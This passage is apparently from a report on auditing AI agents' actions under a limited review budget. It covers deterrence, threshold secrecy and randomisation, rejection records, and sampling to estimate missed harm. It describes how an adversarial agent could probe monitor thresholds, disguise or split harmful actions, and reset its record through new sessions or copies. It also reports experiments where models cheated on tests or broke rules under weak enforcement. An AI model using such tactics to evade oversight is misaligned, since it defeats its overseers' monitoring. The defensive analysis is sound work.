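The last two columns assume that the adversary uses whichever band is best for it. No policy does well in both. The policy in the last row limits the damage from a long series of attempts to a sixth of what a uniform audit allows, but it hardly reduces the damage from one attempt in band 3. The organisation has to either decide which danger it is mainly guarding against, or review all of the most serious actions and audit the rest at random.

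### Whether detection deters

So far, the example has counted only two benefits of a review, blocking the harmful action and letting the organisation shut down the agent. Audit games usually add a penalty that the adversary wants to avoid. If being caught carried a penalty of at least 33,650 on top of the blocked action, the audit rates in the last row of the table would make every attempt unprofitable. Without a penalty, the same rates leave an attempt in band 3 with an expected damage of 971.

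In Yan and colleagues' hospital example, the chance of detection needed to deter an employee also depends on the penalty. The most valuable attack is worth 27 to the employee and costs 1 to carry out, and the penalty for being caught is 15. An employee would give up once the chance of detection reached about 62%, compared with about 96% if there were no penalty.

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Economists later extended this idea to tax evasion. *Location Matters* (2025), a study of small businesses in Indonesia, notes that taxpayers respond more to the chance of detection they perceive than to the actual chance. An audit programme that nobody knows about can therefore catch people without deterring them.

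It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system. An employee can lose a salary or a reputation. An organisation can shut down or retrain an agent, but that deters only an agent whose choices depend on avoiding those outcomes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems that pursue long-term goals in conflict with people's. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening such systems with punishment would add no deterrence, because the systems would already expect people to turn them off.

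That argument depends on what the system expects. If an agent could count on running for another year as long as it behaved well, it would lose that year by being caught, so the threat of detection would deter it somewhat. The argument is strongest, and random audits catch least, when an agent expects to be replaced next week or could escape the organisation's control with a single action.

Agarwal and colleagues use "penalty" differently, to mean a training update that makes the caught behaviour less likely, so its effect doesn't depend on the system fearing punishment. They adjusted the rewards of a small language model and its auditor throughout training, and reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. This is evidence that audits can shape a system during training, but it is little evidence about an agent already in use, whose behaviour doesn't change when a reviewer blocks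 one of its actions.

Current models differ in how they respond to enforcement. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told twelve models to buy office supplies under a regulation that required them to use certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much as others. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule when the instructions didn't mention enforcement. It obeyed 34% of the time when they said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and always when they said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Some other models followed the firmly worded rule whatever the penalty.

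Stating a weak penalty therefore made some models behave worse than stating none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. In the model experiment, however, the fine fell on the company, and the models may have been trying to save it money, an aim a hostile agent wouldn't share. It is safer to apply the result to ordinary agents, whose instructions should state the rule without saying that enforcement is light.

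*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether the prospect of detection, without a fine, reduces cheating. Models were given coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so they could pass every test only by cheating. In half the runs, a note said that a human auditor would review every change to a file. In the planned analysis of five models, the note's effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For individual models, cheating fell from 97% to 75% of runs for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, which was added later and had 60 runs in each condition. The note hardly affected DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini, and two Claude models never cheated with or without it.

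A plainer instruction worked much better. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Much of the cheating may have come from unclear priorities, which an organisation can fix without audits.

Punishment also seems to work differently between AI agents than between people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that, in games where players contribute to a common fund, the option to punish others raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment.

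None of these experiments tested an agent with a hidden aim of its own, but they give enough reason not to rely on deterrence. An organisation should choose audit rates that would be worthwhile even if the risk of detection deterred no agents. Catching one copy of a model is evidence about every other copy, so the organisation should also plan a response that goes beyond stopping the agent that proposed the action.

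### Planning for the worst adversary

The strongest reason to plan for an informed adversary is that the protection doesn't depend on guessing how often agents attempt harm or which disguise they will choose. If the damage figures are right, no choice of band lets the adversary do more damage than the equalised rates allow, and an adversary that had to discover the rule first would do no better. Das and colleagues similarly judge each policy by its worst equilibrium.

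But reviews used to guard against a hypothetical adversary are not available for ordinary harmful actions, such as an agent's honest mistakes, which stay in their bands whatever the rule. Putting all 500 reviews in band 3 stops about eight of these actions a day, while the rates that equalise damage per attempt stop fewer than four. If ordinary harmful actions do the same damage as the adversary's in each band, switching to the equalising rates increases the damage from ordinary actions by about 4,540 a day and reduces the damage from each attempt by the adversary by only 26. The switch is worthwhile only if the adversary makes more than about 173 attempts a day.

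That seems to favour planning for ordinary errors, unless the adversary can do far more damage. If its actions were 1,000 times as harmful as ordinary ones, the change would be worthwhile with one attempt every six days. People who disagree about whether to plan for the worst case may therefore be disagreeing about how harmful it would be.

Yan and colleagues' model allows for both kinds of case by giving each employee a probability of considering an attack, though their experiments set it to 1. An organisation that can't estimate this probability could divide its reviews instead. If it kept 400 of its 500 reviews for band 3 and spread the other 100 at random over bands 1 and 2, at rates roughly proportional to the possible damage, it would miss about 1.6 more ordinary harmful actions a day than if it used all 500 on band 3. But actions in every band would have some chance of review, and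 the total damage an adversary could expect to do before its first detection would be about 161,000 instead of unlimited.

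## Limiting what an adversary learns by testing the thresholds

The previous section assumed that the adversary knew the rule from the start. An adversary that doesn't know the thresholds can still learn about them by seeing which of its actions run, which fail and which have to wait.

### What visible decisions reveal

If the lower threshold is fixed and nothing is random, one acceptance shows that every less suspicious action will also run. Each decision narrows the range where the threshold could be. In the worst case for the organisation, each one halves that range, so ten decisions narrow it about a thousandfold. A delay also suggests that the action went to a person and therefore scored between the two thresholds.

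A real agent would probably learn more slowly, since it doesn't see its scores and has to guess how suspicious each action looks. But it can learn without attempting any harm. In the running example, the system makes 99,900 decisions a day about harmless actions, and each one shows some agent how the system treats that kind of work. The organisation therefore can't count on noticing the tests.

### How people respond to a known cut-off

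Economists have measured how people respond when they know where a cut-off is. They estimate how many cases there would have been at each value without the cut-off, then look for an excess of actual cases just below it, which they call *bunching*.

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates are the same above and below this threshold, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied firms with revenues of €3 million to €9 million between 1995 and 2007 and found that unusually many reported revenue just below the threshold. On average, firms reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6%. Among the firms that responded, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000. The firms' spending on materials and wages suggests that many hid revenue rather than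 simply selling less. The bunching below the threshold was also stronger in sectors whose sales leave more of a paper trail, where extra auditors could find more.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits to avoid being reported. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on several days. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and Lincoln Daily News reports that the Justice Department prosecuted 787 such cases between 2009 and 2014.

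Prosecutions don't show how common the practice is. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) measured a similar response on cryptocurrency exchanges. Some countries required exchanges to check the identity of customers who traded 1,000 dollars or euros or more (100,000 yen in Japan), while others required checks on everyone or had no rule yet. Over two months in 2020, trades bunched below the limit in five of the six groups examined in countries with a limit, but not in the other countries. When the British Virgin Islands introduced a limit during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there but not on unregulated exchanges.

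Nershi describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number of trades. But the paper's formula seems to measure the excess as a multiple of the trades expected in one narrow bin, and the range below the limit contains about ten bins. The excess would then be roughly 20% to 80% of the trades expected in that range, which is still large.

Officials do the same with public contracts. A Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below certain values. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below those values, especially in construction and services. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that some officials in Colombia kept contracts below a threshold by reducing their value, and others by dividing one contract into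 several.

An AI agent could likewise make a harmful action milder or divide it into steps. A milder action does less damage, so the threshold is still useful even if the agent knows it. But dividing the action may not reduce the damage at all, which is another reason to score whole jobs as well as single actions.

### Checking whether a threshold has leaked

All these cut-offs were public, but banks also set confidential thresholds that trigger alerts for staff to review. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) tested whether money launderers had discovered two of these thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They fitted a smooth curve to the sizes of transactions away from each threshold, then checked whether there were more transactions just below the threshold, and fewer above it, than the curve predicted. They found no sign of a leak in about 50,000 transactions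 of one type and 250,000 of another. The bank later dropped one of the thresholds, and the sizes of the transactions it had covered did not detectably change.

This is encouraging but can't rule out a leak. In simulations, the test reliably found bunching when launderers had split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the bunching in the smaller dataset and found it in the larger one under two of three settings.

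An organisation could run the same test on its monitor's scores. The test would work best if many copies of a model changed their behaviour at once. If only a few actions were disguised, the test would not detect them. For example, if 40 harmful actions a day moved from band 5 to band 2, band 2 would grow from 8,910 actions to 8,950, but random variation alone would typically change that number by about 94 from day to day.

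### Making the thresholds harder to learn

The organisation can slow an adversary's learning by making some decisions near a threshold at random. Suppose an adversary wants to know which of two rejection rates applies to some kind of action. If the rates are 0% and 100%, one decision is enough to tell. If they are 40% and 60%, the adversary needs about 65 decisions to be right 95% of the time. Randomness doesn't stop the adversary from learning, and it helps most when the organisation also limits the number of attempts.

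Randomly rejecting a tenth of the actions in band 2 would block 890 harmless actions a day and raise the expected loss by about 7,900. Randomly reviewing a tenth would take 891 reviews. The value-first queue already chooses randomly between review and rejection in band 3, but this doesn't hide the boundary with band 2. If reviewers are accurate, harmful actions in band 3 are blocked either way, while those in band 2 always run. Randomly reviewing a small number of band 2 actions, as in the previous section, would make this boundary harder to locate without blocking as many harmless actions or using as many reviews.

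The system should also store the result of each random draw and reuse it when an agent resubmits the same action. If it accepted half of all borderline actions and drew again on each resubmission, an agent that tried up to three times would get its action accepted 87.5% of the time. The system also has to detect slightly altered versions of the same action, which would otherwise get a new draw.

Another option is to reveal less about each decision. The system could withhold the score, the reason for a rejection, and whether software or a person decided. But an honest agent then can't tell what to fix, so it may give up or propose the same thing again. The system can rarely hide whether it accepted an action, because the agent needs to know whether its work went ahead.

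The system can hide which actions went to review by delaying its automatic decisions, but the cost depends on which ones it delays. With the queue limit of eight cases, a review takes about 20 minutes including the wait. Holding every automatic acceptance for 20 minutes would cost about 16,500 a day, more than three times what the reviews save. Delaying only the notices of automatic rejection would cost about 85 a day. The agent would still know that its action had failed, but not whether a person had reviewed it.

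The organisation can also change the thresholds from time to time, but this only helps if it changes them faster than an adversary can learn them. For example, rejecting all of band 2 on one day in ten, chosen at random, blocks as many actions on average as rejecting a tenth of the band every day. Honest agents get more consistent treatment within each day, but an adversary can learn that day's threshold in the morning and use it in the afternoon.

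A trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, shows the value of moving checks around (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). The trial covered 183 police stations (J-PAL, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*). Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were and responded. According to Banerjee's registry entry for the trial, the best policy would place half the checks on roads that initially had less offending.

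### Remembering earlier rejections

When an adversary tests the thresholds, each rejection is also evidence that it is adversarial. Suppose an agent has a 1% prior chance of being adversarial, and the system rejects adversarial agents' actions ten times as often as other agents'. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and each rejection multiplies them by 10. After three independent rejections the odds are 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%.

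However, rejections often share a cause. An honest agent might start using a new tool that the monitor flags as suspicious, and the system would reject every action with that tool for the same reason. Suppose that after a first rejection, the system rejects each further attempt 50% of the time for honest agents and 80% of the time for adversarial ones. Each later rejection then multiplies the odds that the agent is adversarial by only 1.6.

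| Rejections | Chance that the agent is adversarial, if rejections are independent | Chance with a shared cause |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 21% |

If the later rejections followed automatically from the first, they would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 9%. Correlated warning signs cause the same problem. The organisation can reduce it by counting several rejections with one apparent cause as a single rejection.

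The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose 200 agents each propose 500 actions a day. Under the value-first queue, the system automatically rejects about 508 harmless actions a day, or 2.5 per agent. Suspending every agent after three rejections in a day would suspend nearly half of the honest ones, even if rejections were independent.

Acceptances are also evidence about whether an agent is adversarial. If the system rejects 1% of honest agents' actions and 10% of adversarial agents' actions, three rejections and 97 acceptances reduce the probability that an agent is adversarial from 1% to 0.1%. But an adversary could exploit this by doing a lot of harmless work between attempts to test the thresholds. It seems safer to keep a separate record for each sensitive kind of action, so that routine work can't offset repeated attempts to change access rights.

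A limit on attempts does little if an agent can clear its record of rejections by opening a new session or launching a copy. The organisation could combine the records of all copies of a model, though their rejections are especially likely to share a cause. After several rejections, a cautious response would be to have one person review the whole job, because suspending the agent automatically would often stop honest work.

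### Warning that an action may be audited

A system can also choose what to reveal. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds this choice to the hospital audit games of the previous section. When an employee's request for a patient's record triggers an alert, the system may warn the employee that someone could investigate the access. The employee then either withdraws the request or proceeds, and auditors check some of the alerts at the end of the day. As in the earlier games, the employee knows the probabilities of warnings and audits.

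The payoffs for one type of alert, where the employee and patient share a surname, show why this helps. An attacker gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does, so auditing one in six of these alerts removes the expected gain. The hospital loses 400 for a missed attack and gains 100 for a detected one. Suppose it can audit only 10% of these alerts. Without warnings, the attacker goes ahead and the hospital's expected loss is 350.

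Now suppose the hospital warns 60% of the employees who trigger this alert and uses all its audits on them. One in six warned accesses gets an audit, so a warned attacker has nothing to gain and withdraws. The other 40% get neither a warning nor an audit, and an attacker among them succeeds. The hospital's expected loss falls to 160 with the same number of audits.

Warnings also deter honest staff. In Vanderbilt's records, 18.6% of warned users withdrew their requests. With about 197 alerts of this type a day, the policy above would lead about 22 employees daily to abandon a request that was probably legitimate.

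Yan and colleagues tested the method on 10.75 million record accesses, with simulated attacks and payoffs based on an expert's advice. Compared with a similar policy without warnings, it reduced the hospital's expected loss by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day and by 77% with a budget of 70. With 30 audits, the reduction was only 3% when the researchers assigned a larger loss to each honest withdrawal and held back more audits for repeated requests.

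The method needs those reserved audits because an attacker could withdraw after every warning and try again until a request drew no warning. Yan and colleagues argue that withdrawing essentially reveals the attacker, but that seems too strong when nearly a fifth of warned users withdraw. Someone who withdraws and then repeatedly asks for similar records is more suspicious.

They also assumed a single, perfectly rational attacker. Later audit games, such as the 2026 model by Das and colleagues, allow for many attackers at once, but warnings still work only on attackers who can be deterred. An AI agent with nothing to lose from detection would ignore them, and in the example above it would learn from the absence of a warning that nobody was going to check.

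### Setting priorities against an adversary that adapts

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) studies security teams that receive more alerts than they can investigate. These teams usually rank alerts by suspicion or potential damage, and attackers can work around this fixed order, as in the hospital audits.

In this model, the attacker sees all current alerts and past investigations, and knows the defender's policy but not its next random choice. The defender doesn't see which attacks have taken place. The method starts with a few policies for each side and finds the best random mixture of them. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, adds both to the collection and repeats. The result is a random policy that responds to the current alerts and is hard for the trained attacker to exploit.

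Tong and colleagues tested this on network intrusion and fraud detection, where it did better than the alternatives. It still did better in nearly all cases when they relaxed some assumptions, such as the defender knowing how many attacks the adversary can make. However, the policy's robustness is limited by the attacker used to train it, which chooses from a fixed list of attacks. Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 training method, described in the previous section, also adapts both the attacker and the defender.

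### Whether to keep the rule secret

The argument for publishing the rule is that a good random rule works even if the adversary knows it (see the previous section). The adversary then learns nothing new by testing the rule, and honest users can plan for it.

The argument for secrecy is that an adversary has a harder task if it doesn't know the review rule. In the previous section's example, the equalised audit rates hold the adversary's expected damage per attempt to 774 whether or not it knows them. Using all 500 reviews on band 3 would reduce this to 454 if the adversary did not know the rule and chose that band, but raise it to 800 if the adversary learned the rule and switched to band 2.

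The secret rule is better on average as long as the chance that the adversary has discovered it is below about 92%. That is a strong case for secrecy in this example, but it assumes that an adversary who doesn't know the rule will pick band 3, and a cautious one might pick band 2 instead. The organisation also may not notice when the rule leaks. Jensen and colleagues point to bank employees who helped criminals launder money, and warn that confidential thresholds can give a false sense of security.

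The two approaches are partly compatible. An organisation can choose a rule that it would accept even if the adversary knew it, and still keep the details confidential. Under either approach, it has to keep the outcomes of the random draws secret. The approaches differ in how much known protection they give up for protection that may disappear if the adversary learns the details. It seems wrong to give up much when the harm is irreversible.

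### Announcing where checks will fall

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, a 2006 paper by the economist Edward Lazear, analyses a related question: whether police should announce where they will look for speeding drivers. Suppose they can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $20 to each driver. If the locations are secret, a speeding driver has a 10% chance of a fine anywhere on the road. A $300 fine costs $30 on average, so everyone obeys the limit, and announcing the locations would only free drivers to speed elsewhere. A $150 fine costs $15 on average, so everyone speeds, and announcing the locations would at least make drivers slow down on those 10 miles.

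Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning easy will study everything if the questions are secret, while those who find it hard may study nothing unless they know what the exam will cover.

The police can do better still by announcing a wider area and keeping the exact patrol locations within it secret. If they say all 10 miles of patrols will fall within a 70-mile stretch, a driver who speeds there has about a 14% chance of being fined. With a $150 fine, speeding then costs about $21 on average, which is enough to deter it on all 70 miles.

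Eeckhout, Persico and Petra Todd developed a theory of *crackdowns*, in which police concentrate on some people or places and announce this in advance. Some criminologists think crackdowns work as a bluff that makes offenders overestimate the risk. In the economic theory, crackdowns can work even when everyone knows the true risk, because concentrating the checks raises the risk enough to deter those targeted. In an earlier version, Eeckhout and his co-authors found support for several of the theory's predictions in Belgian traffic data.

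The trial in Rajasthan shows that the main weakness of predictable checks is that offenders can go elsewhere. For AI agents, announcing checks therefore makes most sense when an agent can't cause the harm another way. If reviewers check every attempt to delete the backups, the organisation loses nothing by saying so, and an agent that tests the rule learns only that a person will review the attempt. But announcing checks on one way of copying customer data could lead an agent to steal it another way.

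## Measuring errors from a small sample and resetting the thresholds

Every threshold so far depends on how many harmful and harmless actions fall in each band. Once the system is running, an organisation's main evidence about those numbers is the reviewers' verdicts, which cover an unrepresentative set of actions. Under the value-first queue, reviewers see 500 actions a day, all from band 3, and about 8 of them are harmful. Treating these actions as typical would put the base rate at 1.6%, 16 times too high. The records would also show no missed harm, because nobody reviews bands 1 and 2, where the system accepts 15 harmful actions a day.

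### Why the verdicts mislead

In this problem, which machine-learning researchers call *selective labels*, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime, which is what a bail risk score has to predict. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this to verification bias, a much older problem in medicine. A new test can look more or less accurate than it is when only some patients also get the definitive test.

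In AI control, the problem affects both kinds of automatic decision. A rejected action never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes the same effect when a shop automatically blocks suspected fraud. An accepted action does run, and people will notice some kinds of harm without looking for them, such as a missing backup, but they might not notice that a customer list was stolen.

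Statisticians can often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. In the running example, reweighting fails because there are no verdicts from band 2 to give more weight to.

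The correction is harder still if people choose cases for reasons they don't record. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that analysts can't adjust for information they can't observe. In Italy, the director of the revenue agency sets the criteria for tax audits and researchers don't know them, so *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) warns that estimates of evasion from the audited firms could be seriously biased. Reviewers who pick actions on a hunch may catch more harm, but the organisation can't generalise from what they find.

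### Weighting each verdict by its chance of review

The remedy is to give every action some chance of review, choose by lot, and record the chance. If an action had probability π of review, its verdict then counts 1/π times:

$$\text{estimated harmful actions} = \sum_{\text{reviewed and harmful}} \frac{1}{\pi}$$

When reviewers check 55% of band 3, each harmful action they find there counts as 1.83, so the 8 or so they find give an estimate of 15 for the whole band. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

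The split suggested earlier keeps 400 reviews for band 3 and spreads the other 100 over the accepted bands, at rates proportional to the damage an adversary could do in each. Band 1 gets about 56 reviews and band 2 gets about 44. Each harmful action found in band 2 would then count as about 200 harmful actions, and each one found in band 1 as about 1,600.

These estimates are right on average but far off on any one day. The true number of harmful actions in the accepted bands is 15, but reviewers would find one only about once every 19 days. When they found one, the estimate for those bands would jump to 200 or 1,600, and on all other days it would be zero. The organisation should therefore average these estimates over months.

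The software should make the random draw when the action arrives, and reviewers should check every action it selects, even when they are busy. If they did these audits only in quiet hours, actions proposed during a surge would have no chance of review and the weights would be wrong. A review done only for measurement can wait until after the action has run, though it then can't stop any harm.

The US Internal Revenue Service keeps its random audits separate from its enforcement audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency selects about 15,000 returns a year at random, within groups based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses only these random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to build the score that selects other returns for enforcement. Critics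 object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the agency has been under pressure to do fewer.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate the total underpaid. Their method groups returns by predicted underpayment, samples the high-risk groups more often, and weights the results to account for each return's chance of selection. On random-audit data from 2006 to 2014, it recovered about as much money as the alternatives and gave unbiased, though less precise, estimates. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions also recovered plenty of money, but gave substantially biased estimates of the total. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced this bias.

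### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen actions from bands 1 and 2 and find nothing harmful. The 95% upper bound on the share of harmful actions is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a good shortcut. Though small, a rate of 0.6% would amount to about 590 of the 98,915 accepted actions a day. If the other three bands contain 85 harmful actions, λ could be anything from 0% to 87%.

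The true number of harmful actions accepted is 15 a day, and a sample of 500 would include none of them 93% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would have to check about 19,750 accepted actions, which would take all their time for 40 days. If they recognised only 60% of the harmful actions they saw, it would take 66 days.

A sample with no errors is more informative when other evidence has already narrowed down where errors could be. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, Shipsey and Edwards describe a check on 306,085 pairs of records that two automatic methods had both matched. All but about 4,000 of the pairs also appeared in a trusted set of matches from the 2011 census. Clerks reviewed 500 of the 4,000 and found no errors. By the same arithmetic, this rules out more than about 24 errors, or 0.008% of all the pairs, just within the office's aim of 0.01%. But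 this limit assumes that the trusted set is right about the other 302,000.

An organisation with AI agents has no such set, only known examples of harm, which may not resemble what a real agent does.

### Choosing where to sample

Reviews give more information in some bands than in others. *Stratified sampling* divides the cases into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. *Neyman allocation* chooses the sample sizes that make the estimated total as precise as possible:

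$$n_j \propto N_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of actions in band *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share that are harmful. A band gets more reviews if it is large or if its verdicts vary more. The table shows how this rule would divide 500 reviews if all of them were used for measurement.

| Band | In proportion to size | Neyman allocation | Share of the band reviewed under Neyman allocation |
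|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 450 | 290 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 45 | 129 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 4 | under 1 | 22 | 18% |
| 5 | under 1 | 9 | 18% |

With Neyman allocation, the estimate of the total number of harmful actions (the true total is 100) would have a standard deviation of about 51. With a simple random sample of 500, the standard deviation would be about 141, and simple random sampling would need about 3,700 reviews to match the Neyman result.

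The formula requires estimates of *p<sub>j</sub>*, the values the organisation is trying to measure. Smith, Gammon and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage*, recommend Neyman allocation when reasonable estimates exist. Otherwise they suggest *inverse sampling*, in which reviewers continue until they have found a set number of errors. Whatever the error rate, the estimate's standard deviation is about 10% of its value if reviewers find 102 errors and about 50% if they find six. In the running example, finding six harmful actions among the accepted ones would take nearly 80 days.

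An adversary makes Neyman allocation less useful. Suppose the agent disguised the 40 harmful actions in band 5 so that they scored in band 1. The estimated total would still be right on average, because the weights depend only on the chance of review, but its standard deviation would rise from 51 to about 122. Reviewers would see any of the 45 harmful actions in band 1 on only about one day in seven. An agent that knew the allocation would have good reason to choose band 1, which has the lowest chance of review. The organisation can limit this by setting a minimum review rate for every band, though this makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Henderson and colleagues' method has a similar option, which they added to make the estimates more stable.

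Smith and colleagues also never sample pairs that are very unlikely to match, such as a man's record and a woman's, because errors there are too rare to matter. This would be dangerous in AI control, where an adversary could freely use any kind of action left unsampled because it looked harmless. An organisation could safely leave out only actions that *cannot* do harm, such as reading a file in a sealed test environment.

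The last stage of automatic matching between the 2011 census and a follow-up survey rejected just over four million pairs, of which 16,000 (0.4%) were true matches. *A simple sampling method* tested, on artificial records, whether such errors could be estimated by having clerks review a sample from every range of scores, including those below the cut-off. The resulting estimates were fairly close to the truth.

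### Sampling to a fixed budget

Lam and colleagues developed a more detailed design that lets an organisation set the precision separately for each group. They tested it on 50,000 historical records of people, some of them duplicates, for which the true matches were known. A linkage model scored 478,307 candidate pairs, which they divided into ten bands by score. They then split each band into smaller groups by which fields agreed, the person's gender, and how ambiguous the record was. They ranked a record as more ambiguous the more plausible matches it had and the less likely it was to have a match at all.

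Each group gets a target margin of error *w*. The number of pairs to review is then

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)\,N}{z^2\,p(1-p) + w^2(N-1)}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs in the group, *p* is the model's estimate of the share that match, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margins ran from 7 percentage points in the lowest bands to 3 in the highest, and were tighter for ambiguous records. To fit a budget, Lam and colleagues multiplied every margin by the same factor. Doubling the margins cuts the reviews to roughly a quarter and keeps the priorities between groups the same.

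The original margins required reviews of 109,479 pairs, or 22.9%. The budget version aimed for 5%, but rounding and approximation brought it to 7.2%.

| | 22.9% reviewed | 7.2% reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error in the overall match rate (percentage points) | 4.24 | 9.32 |
| Error in band 3 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Error in band 4 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Error in band 5 | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| Error in band 8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
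| Error in band 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The smaller budget roughly doubled the overall error, and the increase was largest in the middle bands, where matches and non-matches are mixed. The sample also represented the patterns of agreement less accurately, though it still covered the ambiguous records well. The study treated every clerical verdict as correct.

These errors are surprisingly large. A simple random sample of 34,263 pairs, the number in the budget version, would typically miss the overall match rate by about 0.2 points. Lam and colleagues attribute the errors in the middle bands to how mixed those bands are. But the error barely changed over five runs, with a maximum of 9.36. Random sampling error would vary from run to run, so something in the design or the calculation probably biased the estimates. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a smaller budget reduces accuracy.

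A model's own probabilities can be badly wrong. In band 6, the model gave pairs an average match probability of 2%, but 71% were true matches. An organisation that trusted an AI monitor with errors this large, and never sampled the actions it scored as safe, would have no way to discover them.

Margins in percentage points would also be too coarse for rare harm. In band 1 of the running example, a margin of 3 points amounts to 2,700 harmful actions a day. Smith and colleagues instead set their target margins as a share of the estimate.

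### Using the monitor's predictions without trusting them

Dasylva (2014), in *Design-based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files*, shows how to combine a model's predictions with a small clerical sample. Applied to an agent's actions, the method adds up the monitor's predicted probability for every action, then uses the reviewed sample to correct the total:

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{\text{all}} \hat p + \sum_{\text{reviewed}} \frac{\text{verdict} - \hat p}{\pi}$$

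The verdict is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The better the monitor's predictions, the smaller the corrections and the more precise the estimate. Even with bad predictions, the estimate is right on average as long as the predictions don't use the sampled verdicts. Dasylva suggests sampling most heavily where the model is least certain. He also cites a warning that spot-checking, a common way to set thresholds in record linkage, has no sound statistical basis.

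The method helps only when the predictions distinguish between cases in the same group. In the running example, every action in a band has the same *p*, so the method would give the same result as weighting the verdicts within each band. The method also does little for very rare harm, because each harmful action that reviewers find in band 1 still adds about as much to the estimate as before.

### Showing that errors are within a limit

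An organisation may only need to know that its error rate is below some limit. The number of reviews it needs then depends on how close the true rate is to that limit. Shipsey and Edwards' plan gives figures for a limit of 1,629 missed matches among 60,000 unmatched records. To be 95% sure of meeting it, with no prior evidence, the office would have to check 470 records if the true number of missed matches was 1,000, and 9,730 if it was 1,500. At 1,600, it would have to check all 60,000.

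The office therefore planned to improve its matching before measuring it formally. Clerks would check 800 unmatched records, and if more than 18 turned out to have a match, the office would adjust the software or retrain the clerks and draw another 800. The final check would need about 2,000 records if the clerks found 18 missed matches, but about 9,000 if they found 20.

This also seems a good model for setting an agent's thresholds. A rule that only just meets its limit is almost impossible to verify, so the organisation should aim for a comfortable margin. Each round also needs a new sample, because thresholds chosen to fit one sample will look better on that sample than they really are.

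Standard tools for this work are still new. In *QUAIL*, Linaker, Maizey and colleagues (2026) describe a package from the Office for National Statistics that covers sampling, clerical review and confidence intervals. They report that organisations seldom use standard methods to check linked data.

### Dividing the reviews between deciding and measuring

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers investigate claims with high scores for predicted fraud risk most often, but not always, and low-scoring claims rarely, but with some probability. An insurer that investigated only the highest-scoring claims would learn nothing about new types of fraud that score low, and its predictions might never improve.

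The organisation in the running example could divide its 500 reviews like this.

| Use | Reviews per day | Selection |
|---|---:|---|
| Deciding cases | 365 | By lot within band 3 |
| Auditing accepted actions | 100 | By lot, 56 in band 1 and 44 in band 2 |
| Auditing rejected actions | 10 | By lot, 5 each in bands 4 and 5 |
| Measuring the reviewers | 25 | Planted cases |

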